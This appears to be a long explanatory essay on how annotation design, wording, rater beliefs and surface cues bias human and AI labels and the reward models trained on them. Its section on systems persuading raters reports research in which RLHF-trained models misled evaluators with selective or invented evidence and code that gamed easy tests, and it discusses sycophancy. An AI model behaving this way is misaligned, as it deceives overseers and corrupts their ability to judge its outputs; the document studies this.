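The order of the items also matters. Eckman and colleagues report in their slides that people labelled the same moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after milder ones, but only 33% of the time after worse ones. This is a contrast effect, like the one that makes an ordinary politician seem honest next to a disgraced one. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) similarly reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective texts.

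Random order prevents a deliberate sequence of this kind, but raters' judgements may still change as they work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, reanalysed the data from the five layouts and found that the fiftieth tweet in a batch was 2.8 points less likely to be labelled hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. They suggest tiredness or boredom as the cause.

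This evidence is weaker than it looks because every annotator who received a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so the same tweets came late for all 15. Those tweets may have been a little milder by chance, and the published margins of error don't fully account for this because they treat the 44,550 labels as independent when there were only 3,000 tweets. Shuffling the order separately for each annotator would have ruled out this explanation at no extra cost.

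Developers often order items for reasons unrelated to the raters. In active learning, for example, they send raters the items for which a model's predictions are least certain. If this produces long runs of extreme cases, the 18-point contrast effect is more relevant than the small drift.

### Three questions about a path

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the layout the same and changed only the question. Their participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid. It loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then chose between pairs of short paths. Nine people answered each of these questions:

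- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Suppose a vehicle on one path makes three moves away from its destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1 point. On another path, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects no coins, for a total of −3. The first path has the better immediate outcome, but it leaves the vehicle six moves further from its destination than the second, so the second shows better decision-making. Someone asked only which path they prefer could reasonably choose either.

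Asking about immediate outcomes made people's choices fit the points scored along each path slightly but significantly better, in the statistical sense, than asking the neutral question did. Asking about decision-making also moved choices in the intended direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in some of the other experiments tended to judge paths by the quality of the decisions anyway, which may be why that wording had little effect.

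With nine people per question, even the statistically significant result is fragile. The test appears to treat each choice as independent, but choices by the same person tend to be alike. Two or three unusual participants could therefore have produced a small shift.

In a follow-up, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly, just as a poor one, such as buying a lottery ticket, can turn out well. They asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make them consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had scored. The wording did not clearly have this effect, but it significantly shifted choices towards the path with the better decisions, regardless of luck.

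Stronger interventions worked better. In an experiment with 124 people, those who saw each path's score on one of the two criteria followed that criterion more closely, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to calculate a score also worked, but the effect carried over to a new game only for the simpler criterion, adding up points. People trained on the other criterion, the quality of decisions, reported more trouble concentrating and may have been tired by the time they reached the new game.

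Survey researchers usually look for wording that influences people as little as possible, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to influence raters deliberately. They propose getting raters to choose in the way a training algorithm assumes people choose. They argue that this changes how raters express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. This claim is reasonable for the game, where everyone had learned the same scoring rules. It is harder to defend when raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, because many of them have no settled view on that.

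The raters also compared paths on a grid, not text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most chatbot training deals with single replies, for which their criteria largely coincide, and they expect the differences to matter more for longer tasks. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters of chatbot replies to different wordings of the comparison question. The grid experiments show that wording can affect pairwise comparisons, but they do not measure the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF.

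### How a wording effect enters training

Even without that experiment, it is possible to calculate what a given shift in choices would do to a reward model. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the gap between two outputs' scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two outputs. Turning the formula round gives the gap that fits a share p of raters who prefer A:

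r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. If 60% of raters prefer A under one wording, the reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. If 70% prefer it under another, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. This shift of 10 percentage points roughly doubles the reward for whatever A has and B lacks. The same shift has a larger effect when opinion is lopsided. Going from 85% to 95%, for example, adds 1.21 to the gap.

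The larger reward matters because a system has to trade one quality against another. Suppose 65% of raters prefer a cautious reply to an incautious one, a reward gap of 0.62, and wording affects only how much raters favour detail. If the scores simply add up, a reward model trained on the first wording scores a cautious, brief reply higher than an incautious, detailed one, because the gap for detail is only 0.41. Under the second wording that gap is 0.85, so the order reverses, even though raters favour caution as much as before.

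Training can then exaggerate the difference. In a common form of RLHF, developers also penalise the system for straying from its earlier behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the best solution multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If β is 0.2 and the system originally produced A and B equally often, it ends up producing A in 88% of these cases with the 60% wording and in about 99% with the 70% wording.

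Wording matters most when raters are almost evenly split. If a change in wording moves raters from 52% in favour of A to 48%, the trained system goes from choosing A 60% of the time to choosing it 40% of the time, even though an opinion researcher would report either split as a tie.

Real reward models learn from many different pairs, most of which only one or a few raters have seen, so they won't reproduce these gaps exactly. But collecting more comparisons under the same wording won't remove the effect.

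### What counts as "helpful"?

Developers often tell raters to prefer the reply that is more helpful, harmless or honest. Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2025), cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that raters have substantial discretion in interpreting such principles and often reach different judgments.

A user might ask how to stop taking a prescribed sedative by the weekend. Reply A gives a schedule, while reply B explains the danger of stopping suddenly and suggests ringing a doctor. Two raters told to choose the more helpful reply can both follow that instruction and still disagree. One who takes "helpful" to mean doing what the user asked will probably choose A, and one who takes it to mean good for the user will probably choose B.

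If 60% of raters read the word the first way and choose A 90% of the time, and the rest choose A 20% of the time, A wins 62% of the comparisons. The reward model learns a mild preference for A, scoring it about 0.5 higher than B. Trained on the first group alone, it would score A 2.2 higher, and trained on the second alone, it would score B 1.4 higher, so the learned preference describes neither group. It would also change if the developer hired a different mix of raters, even if no rater changed their mind.

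More exact instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) borrowed the legal distinction between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, while "do not drive at excessive speed" is a standard, which leaves drivers and judges to decide what is excessive. They randomly assigned 307 annotators to label images using clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard, and promised some of them a £3 bonus for accuracy.

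Annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with the standard, while the bonus improved accuracy by only 3%. Those with both the rules and the bonus were the most accurate, labelling about 87% of the images correctly, but they took 32% longer per image than those with the standard and no bonus. Annotators also found the rules more helpful than the standard and had trouble with fewer images.

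Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, and there may not be one for the reply about the sedative. A rule such as "prefer the reply that mentions a doctor" would make raters agree, but their labels would then reflect the developer's view of what is helpful. That is fine if a company wants raters to apply a safety policy it has already chosen, but not if it wants to learn what people value.

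Rules suit frequent, similar cases, because whoever writes them has to foresee each situation. Users ask chatbots about almost everything, so most rating instructions will have to combine a few firm rules with some broad standards. The standards work better if they split "helpful" into separate questions, such as whether the reply did what the user asked and whether following it could hurt the user. Developers then have to decide openly how to weigh the answers, instead of leaving each rater to do it privately.

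Steps that come before the rating can matter too. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of how to bring annotators' lived experience into their work, compares 60 people whose task had an added elicitation step with 44 whose task did not. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it. The difference is statistically significant and appeared among people with and without relevant experience. It doesn't show which average is more accurate, because considering more reasons for concern tends to raise a harm rating whether or not it would otherwise have been too low.

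### AI models as annotators

Many researchers now use AI models for labelling, and some developers use them instead of human raters when training other models. Models don't get bored or rush, so one might expect them to be less sensitive to layout than people are.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving seven AI models the 3,000 tweets from the five-layout experiment. They varied whether the models labelled hate speech and offensive language together (and in which order) or separately, whether tweets came one at a time or in batches of six, and whether the models also had to state their confidence. Each model went through all twelve resulting designs three times.

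When a model repeated the same task, it mostly gave the same labels, with agreement typically at 0.91 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.76 when the model labelled the same tweets in a different design. A researcher who checked the labels only by rerunning one design would miss this drop and conclude that they were very reliable.

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. Much of this variation came from the choice of model; GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o mini 39.8%. With 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the share of offensive language is 1.5 points. When Reiter and colleagues included the variation between runs, designs and models, the margin rose to 12.8 points.

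The comparison with people is less clear because the human annotators did not give confidence scores or rate tweets in batches. With the confidence-score designs excluded, the spread between designs was 1.4 times as large for the AI models as for people on offensive language, and 1.9 times as large on hate speech. Batching may explain some of the models' larger spread. On offensive language, it had the largest average effect of any design choice, lowering the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points.

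The same design change sometimes affected people and AI models differently. Putting the hate-speech and offensive-language labels on one screen lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, while asking the models for both labels at once, with offensive language first, raised it by 2.7 points. The models also differed from each other. Batching raised hate-speech labels in three of them and lowered them in the other four. A developer therefore cannot assume that results from testing a task on people will hold for an AI model, or that results from one model will hold for another.

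Developers also cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to decide which labels to discard. The models' stated confidence matched how consistent their labels were much better than how often those labels agreed with people's. Asking the models to state their confidence changed the labels too, raising the share of items labelled as offensive language by 2.3 percentage points.

Reiter and colleagues kept the wording of the instructions constant, so their results probably understate the total sensitivity. They also studied labels for single tweets, not comparisons between two replies, and did not include Claude or Gemini models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) did vary the wording, using texts of the kind business researchers study. In this preliminary draft, they report that small choices, such as how to phrase the prompt and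 which model to use, shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points, a range too wide to help much in predicting the shift in any one task.

Camuffo and colleagues argue that when a criterion is vague, an AI model relies on surface features such as fluency or promotional language. They describe a remedy from the study of human raters, which is to give a concrete example for each point on the scale. They also warn that because AI labels are so cheap, a researcher may be tempted to try dozens of prompts and keep the one that gives the desired result, a problem that hardly arises with human raters.

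### Using more than one version

Kern and colleagues could not say which of their five layouts was best, and they suggest that developers build some variation into the task. As with question order, randomising the layout lets developers measure its effect but does not remove it. A reward model trained on ratings collected with several layouts is also less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

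The number of raters limits what such a test can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 60% to 70%, a developer needs about 350 independent judgments per wording. If each rater makes 50 judgments and raters' habits explain 3% of the variation, the developer needs about 870 judgments, or 18 raters, per wording. That is twice as many people as answered each question about the paths, but a small expense for a company that buys hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

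It is better to use a single layout when comparing two AI systems. Reiter and colleagues caution that this protects the comparison only if the layout affects both systems equally. For example, a screen that shows the first ten lines of each reply and hides the rest behind a button will disadvantage a system that puts its main point at the end.

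## What raters believe about the AI system, and the surface cues they rely on

Two raters who care about the same things can answer the same question differently because they expect different things of the AI system. Suppose a driverless car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road saves 10 minutes, and going over the cliff is as bad as losing 500 minutes. A rater who expects the car to go over once in a hundred trips should prefer the short road, which gains 4.9 minutes on average (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500). A rater who expects it to go over three times in a hundred should prefer the long road, because the short one loses 5.3 minutes. A reward model trained on their choices would treat this as a disagreement about the value of safety, although the raters disagree only about how likely the car is to crash.

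Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use a similar cliff road to argue that raters judge an action partly by what they think the system will do next. Their model has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(path 1 preferred to path 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(A₁ − A₂))

A₁ and A₂ measure how much better or worse each path's actions are than what the rater imagines the system would normally do in the same situations, taking likely consequences into account. α sets how strongly the rater's choice depends on the difference between A₁ and A₂.

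Raters who assume that the system will behave perfectly can encourage it to attempt things it cannot do. Dandekar and colleagues argue that the best belief for raters to hold is the one that produces the best system after training. They prove that, in a simple setting, misjudging the value of an action by δ lowers the trained system's performance by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the original error.

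They also simulated raters who judged a program moving across a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The program sometimes moved at random, and the raters' assumptions about how often it did so were sometimes wrong. The table shows the trained program's average score.

| Random moves the raters assumed | 0% in fact | 10% in fact | 30% in fact | 50% in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
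| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best score in three of the four columns. The exception was the program that moved at random 10% of the time, where raters who assumed it never did so produced a better result than raters who knew the truth. The largest losses came from underestimating a perfect program. Losses from overestimating an error-prone one were much smaller, so the simulation gives little support for telling raters to assume that a program performs badly.

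### A video before the rating

Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups to test whether real people's beliefs affect their choices. One group watched a video of a simulated car obeying the traffic laws and successfully overtaking a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. A control group saw no video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of lawful drives. In each pair, the car followed the same route for the same length of time, but drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. For example, it might overtake a slow car in the faster clip and stay behind it in the cautious one. The faster drive was the better choice only for someone who trusted the car to repeat it safely.

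Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, which required them to be extremely confident that normal driving was better than hitting a guardrail or running a red light. The researchers then randomly dropped four people from each of the two larger groups, leaving 46 in each. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crash made more cautious choices than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that, if there were no ties, a random person who had seen the crash would be more cautious than a random person who had seen good driving about 66% of the time. Because the groups were small, the margin of error on delta is about 0.24, so the true effect could be slight or substantial.

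Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for good driving). The experiment therefore can't show which video changed people's answers, or whether both did.

Analysing only the extremely confident answers is a more serious weakness. Dandekar and colleagues defend this by arguing that people on paid research websites often report low confidence when they have rushed or lost interest. But participants reported their confidence after watching the video, which may have affected it. Suppose everyone prefers the cautious drive in 9 of the 15 pairs, whichever video they saw. People who saw the crash are extremely confident about 6 of those 9 choices and 2 of the other 6, while people who saw good driving are extremely confident about 4 of each. The answers analysed are then 75% cautious in the crash group and 50% in the other, although the videos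 changed nobody's choices.

The researchers expect that a less conservative analysis would strengthen their result. A less conservative statistical test may do that, but including the answers they left out wouldn't necessarily, and they don't report a result for the full set. Developers usually train reward models on hesitant choices as well as confident ones, so analyzing all the answers would also give a better idea of the effect in practice.

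It is also unclear whether the crash changed people's beliefs about this car or just reminded them that driving is dangerous. After the video, participants wrote about skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the comments from 1 to 10 for safety. Comments from people who had seen the crash got lower ratings, which fits both explanations. Showing another group a crash by a different car would help tell them apart.

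### Calibration and manipulation

If a video can change people's choices, developers can use one to correct raters' beliefs or to get the ratings they want. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation by whether the examples represent how the system really behaves. Developers are calibrating raters when they show unfiltered samples, failures included, but manipulating them when they hide the failures to make raters more trusting, even if every clip is genuine.

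By this standard, neither video in the experiment would be suitable for real training, because each showed only one extreme. A small random sample can also mislead. If a system fails in 5% of cases, ten random examples will include no failures about 60% of the time. Developers should give raters the measured failure rate along with the examples, and say what kinds of task that rate covers.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend repeating this during training, with new samples from the latest version of the system. This keeps raters' beliefs up to date, but the theory depends on what raters believe about the system after training, which nobody can observe yet. A rater who sees today's system fail may reject an approach that the system will soon be able to carry out. Developers can tell raters which weaknesses they expect training to fix and which are permanent, such as a car's wide turning circle,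 although raters need some technical knowledge to use this information.

Raters' beliefs about an AI system matter more when they judge agents than when they compare two complete answers to a factual question, because with complete answers they have little need to predict what the system will do next. For example, a rater comparing an agent that edits a live database directly with one that makes a backup first has to consider how often such agents make mistakes.

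### Judging in order to teach

Raters may also change their answers because they know an AI system will learn from those answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

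In their first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half supposedly came from an AI system and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI system they would meet in a later session. These participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. They rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but about the same number of higher offers.

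The participants might have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, so in a second experiment, with 335 people, the researchers told one group that only other participants would meet the AI system. This group rejected low offers about as often as people who expected to meet it themselves, and both groups rejected more than the control group.

The extra rejections could be a demand effect, or people may have been deliberately teaching the AI system to be fair. Teaching fits the size of the effect better. The published test statistics imply differences of about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second, compared with an average of about 0.2 when researchers tell people what to expect. But the reminder appeared in every round, so it was stronger than most hints, and the webcam may have made people feel watched.

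Rejecting low offers also cost participants little. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same general result. The researchers also invited people back to play again, telling them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI system still rejected more low offers. Anyone rejecting offers only to teach the AI would have had no reason to continue, so the researchers concluded that the behaviour had become a habit. People may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices.

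WashU's press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) notes that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggests that participants may not have been thinking about the AI system's future, and that the experiment may simply have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

Later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), gave people a selfish reason to accept low offers. Participants trained an AI system that would respond to proposals in a later session. Accepting low offers could earn them money immediately and train the system to accept their own low offers later. They still rejected unfair offers, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation. The result is evidence against selfish calculation, but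 weaker evidence against deliberate teaching, because someone who had carefully decided to make the system fair would also reject unfair offers.

The most likely explanation is that people wanted the AI system to be fair and that a reminder also made fairness more prominent. To separate teaching from a demand effect, researchers could show two groups the same webcam, but tell one that the system will learn to make fair offers and the other that it will learn to predict what people normally accept. People who want to teach the system well should behave more naturally in the second group.

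Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgments to teach a system the norms they want. This is plausible, but the participants were playing a game for money, not rating outputs. If raters do behave this way, someone who dislikes long safety warnings may still choose a reply with one because it seems right for the public. That choice is useful if the developer wants to know how the system should treat everyone, but misleading if the developer wants to know what this rater likes to read.

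Developers should therefore state the purpose of the ratings and whose interests the rater should consider. Otherwise some raters will act as customers and others as teachers, and the teachers may want different things. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours.

### Confidence, length and agreement

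Raters who can't judge whether an answer is correct can still notice whether it sounds confident, looks thorough or agrees with what they already think. These cues are often reasonable to use, because a person who explains something fluently and at length usually knows more about it than one who hesitates. But an AI system can explain a false claim as fluently as a true one, so the cues are less reliable for judging its answers.

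Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared overall ratings with specific errors. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, from 1 to 5, and another group checked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because it takes more work to find a false statement than to notice a refusal.

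Asking separately about accuracy helps only partly. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers written for a different request. Raters gave these a lower overall rating than the other answer on the screen more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. But raters also marked more factual errors in these answers, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Their low opinion of the whole answer seems to have influenced their judgment of its facts.

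In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the AI models to respond either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They checked some of the outputs themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They reported more errors in the uncertain answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

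The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their checks weren't fully independent. Asking for an uncertain tone also changed the content. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and among the remaining answers, the uncertain ones still tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. A cleaner test would be to take one answer, change only phrases such as "it is certain that" to "it may be that", and show each version to a random half of the raters.

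Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This may overstate how much a confident tone raises ratings, since good answers may sound more confident because they are good. Linguistic complexity correlated with quality ratings at 0.53, and the researchers' own checks found fewer factual errors in complex answers, so some cues are informative about accuracy.

Length and formatting can work in the same way. A long answer with headings and a numbered list looks organised before anyone has read it. Developers can allow for length by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

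P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + b × d))

Here d is how much longer A is than B, in hundreds of words, and b is the effect of each extra hundred. If b is 0.3, an answer that is 200 words longer but no better will win about 65% of the time. The developer then trains the system on r and leaves out the length term. But longer answers may be better because they cover more, in which case leaving out the length term also removes some real quality. Pairs in which someone has padded one answer without adding content give a better estimate of b.

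Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them, which leads to AI systems that flatter users (sycophancy). *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people trusted and preferred an AI system that affirmed their views, even when its advice made their intentions less constructive. Developers can record raters' views on a topic beforehand and check whether people on opposite sides prefer different answers. On questions of fact, such a difference suggests that some raters are judging whether an answer agrees with them instead of whether it is accurate.

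### When systems learn to persuade their raters

Training on human ratings can reinforce behavior that raters reward by mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and used 250 questions for each task.

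The question-answering model was trained in two ways, once with a reward model based on judgments of this kind of argument and once with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI replies. In all three cases, people approved the outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more correct.

| | Wrong judgments: before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs approved: before | After |
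|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | Not given here | 18.3 points higher |

With the task-specific reward, the readers' judgments were less accurate than chance. The trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly faulty reasoning. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. Nobody had asked for misleading outputs, but the programming reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, so training favoured programs that passed easy tests. The students checked programs in a similar way.

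The conditions made checking difficult. Readers had three minutes with a reference passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), so to finish it they would have had to read about five times faster than most adults do. The models were also much weaker than current ones. More careful raters or more capable models could change the results.

Still, the study shows that discarding uncertain ratings would leave many mistakes in place, because people more often approved wrong outputs with high confidence after RLHF. However, the bonus scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure, so their stated confidence is hard to interpret. An automated method that was nearly perfect at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs did no better than chance on the RLHF model's outputs.

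A more recent experiment suggests that people's opinions of an AI system won't reveal its influence either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reports that tailoring a conversation to people's context changed their decisions, with no detectable change in how they evaluated the AI system. Even without personalisation, 26.7% reconsidered their rankings after a conversation that used established persuasion techniques. Some would probably have changed their minds anyway on a second look. But a developer who asks raters only whether they trusted the system or found it helpful could miss a change in their decisions.

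When lay raters can't check answers alone, developers should give the raters reliable sources and enough time to read them, or send the answers to experts. If experts are too expensive to rate everything, they can check a random sample. If the sample includes 200 wrong answers, developers can estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, how often lay raters approve wrong answers. The experts shouldn't see the lay ratings before giving their own.

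### Seeing the AI system's answer first

To save time, developers often have an AI model propose a label and ask people to confirm or correct it. The proposal can work like an anchor in a survey, and it gives a hurried annotator an easy answer. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, suggestions from a biased AI system influenced how people classified items.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked ten tables of emissions data that an AI model had already labelled. They showed a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected, apparently to save work. This resembles the way annotators avoid labels that lead to follow-up questions. Making people select a label even when they agree with the AI model would reduce the work they save by leaving its suggestion alone.

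The accuracy of the suggestions in the first three tables did not affect how people handled the other seven. This seems to conflict with the driving experiment, in which people's choices differed after a single video. One possible reason is that annotators could compare each label with the table, whereas nobody could check how the car would drive in future. Another possible reason, which *Bias in the Loop* also raises, is that people already had firm beliefs about AI that a few examples couldn't change.

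Annotators who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer errors uncorrected. More than half did not answer the survey about their attitudes, so this may not hold for them. Recruiting only people who dislike AI would be unwise, since they may judge other tasks less fairly. A more direct way to find annotators who accept every suggestion is to insert some that are known to be wrong.

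Asking for a judgment before showing the AI's suggestion records what the person thought alone, but many people will still change their answer. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants answered first and then saw an AI recommendation. When it differed from their answer, people in the control group followed it 79% of the time. Telling people that a member of the research team would review their use of AI lowered that rate by 6.9 points and made their answers less accurate, because they ignored good recommendations. Warning annotators not to rely on AI can therefore make the labels worse.

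Whether to use people's first or final answers depends on what the labels are for. Suppose people label items with two options and are right 75% of the time, while an AI model is right 85% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. They will initially agree on 67.5% of the items. If people then switch to the model's answer in 79% of the disagreements, their accuracy rises to about 83%, so the final labels are better for training another system. But those labels match the model's answers 93% of the time, so a developer who used them to test the model would overestimate its accuracy by 8 points. The first answers avoid that bias but contain more human errors, so the developer still needs some items whose answers experts have checked independently.

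## Testing whether answers are stable, and handling those that are not

To test whether answers are stable, survey researchers run panel studies, in which they interview the same people several times. Each round of interviews is called a wave. Philip Converse studied a panel of Americans whom the University of Michigan interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive waves, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

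Converse doubted that so many people had changed their minds. The totals hardly moved, so people switching in one direction would have had to balance those switching in the other almost exactly. Answers given four years apart also matched about as well as answers given two years apart. If 20% of people had really switched sides every two years, 80% would have given the same answer after two years but only 68% after four (64% who never switched and 4% who switched twice).

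### Fixed opinions and coin flips

Converse proposed instead that the public consists of two groups. People in one have a fixed opinion and always report it, while people in the other have none and answer as if flipping a coin. If f is the share with fixed opinions, the share giving the same answer in two waves is:

agreement = f + (1 − f) / 2

Suppose that 80% of people give the same answer twice. Then f, the share with fixed opinions, is 60%. The other 40% choose between the two answers at random with equal odds, so half of them repeat their answer by chance. If 62% of the whole sample favour the policy, the random answers contribute 20 points of that. The remaining 42 points come from the 60% with fixed opinions, so 70% of that group are in favour.

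A third wave can test the model. Under the model, anyone who changed sides between the first two waves must be a coin-flipper, so this group should split evenly in the third. The 80% of respondents who repeated their answer consist of 60% with fixed opinions and 20% who are coin-flippers and gave the same answer twice by chance. All of the former and half of the latter should repeat it again, which is 87.5% of those who repeated it the first time.

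The model fitted almost perfectly for one question, about whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Among people who had changed sides, Converse expected no correlation between the second and third answers and found one of 0.004. Among the rest, he expected 0.47 and found 0.49. He concluded that less than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. The model fitted the other questions less well, and Converse thought a few people had truly changed their minds on those.

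The zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. When answers are reduced to yes and no, and support and agreement stay the same across all three waves, people who changed sides will show no correlation whether or not they are guessing. How they split is more informative. All three accounts in this table produce 62% support and 80% agreement in every pair of waves.

| Account | People with fixed opinions | Support among them | Side-changers in favour in the third wave |
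|---|---|---|---|
| Guessers flip a fair coin | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Guessers say yes 80% of the time | 37.5% | 32% | 80% |
| Nobody guesses, but 11% of answers are mistakes | 100% | 65% | 62% |

With biased guessing, most people who hold an opinion oppose a policy that appears to have 62% support. A third wave would reveal the bias if all guessers leaned the same way. But it would not if half of them said yes 80% of the time and the other half only 20%, perhaps because supporters of different parties interpret a bill's name differently. People who changed sides between the first two waves would then split evenly in the third, as the coin-flip model predicts, even though only 37.5% of all respondents have fixed opinions and 82% of those are in favour.

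### Is the question to blame?

Christopher Achen, one of the critics who blamed vague questions more than the people answering them, reanalysed the same panel in 1975. With three waves, researchers can separate measurement error from real change, if the error is random and equally large each time. One common formula is:

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between answers in the first and second waves, and so on. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's attitudes. If all three correlations are 0.4, reliability is also 0.4, and dividing each correlation by the reliability gives a corrected correlation of 1. The attitudes would then be perfectly stable, and 60% of the variation in answers would be error.

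The formula does not identify the source of the error, which can come from people answering at random or from bad questions. Smith criticizes the question that best fitted Converse's model for combining two industries and not defining "to handle". Someone who wanted power companies to be private but strictly regulated, and also wanted some public housing for the poor, could strongly agree one day and strongly disagree the next without changing their mind.

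Bad wording cannot explain all unstable answers, though. Converse pointed to a later panel in which people rated how warmly they felt towards politicians. Ratings of Edward Kennedy correlated at 0.72 over two years and 0.67 over four, compared with 0.45 and 0.34 for the less famous senator Henry Jackson. If the correlation was the same in both two-year periods, the formula gives a reliability of 0.78 for Kennedy and 0.58 for Jackson. The questions differed only in the politician's name, so the gap is most likely because more people had no real view of Jackson.

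The answers of people who changed sides on power and housing were still weakly related to their views on other domestic issues, so they were not entirely random either. In 1956, the average association was 0.09 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.45 for people who kept to one side. In 1958, the figures were 0.13 and 0.41. Smith also found that people who admitted having no opinion in 1956 gave somewhat consistent answers in 1958 and 1960, though less consistent than other people's. He concludes that answers range from pure guesses to settled convictions, with no sharp line between them.

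The corrections have their own problems. They sometimes produce a correlation above 1, which is impossible, and in one data set this happened in 16 of 32 calculations. They also count the effect of a passing mood as error, even if the person meant the answer at the time. And some analyses left out everyone who had said "don't know" in any wave, which removed 30% to 50% of Achen's sample.

### Several questions on one subject

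In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder revived the argument that flawed questions make answers unstable. They averaged each person's answers to many questions in the same broad area, such as the government's role in the economy or moral issues. The averages were much more stable over time than answers to single questions, and adding questions made them steadily more stable. With enough questions, the averages were nearly as stable as party loyalty and predicted votes for president much better than single answers did.

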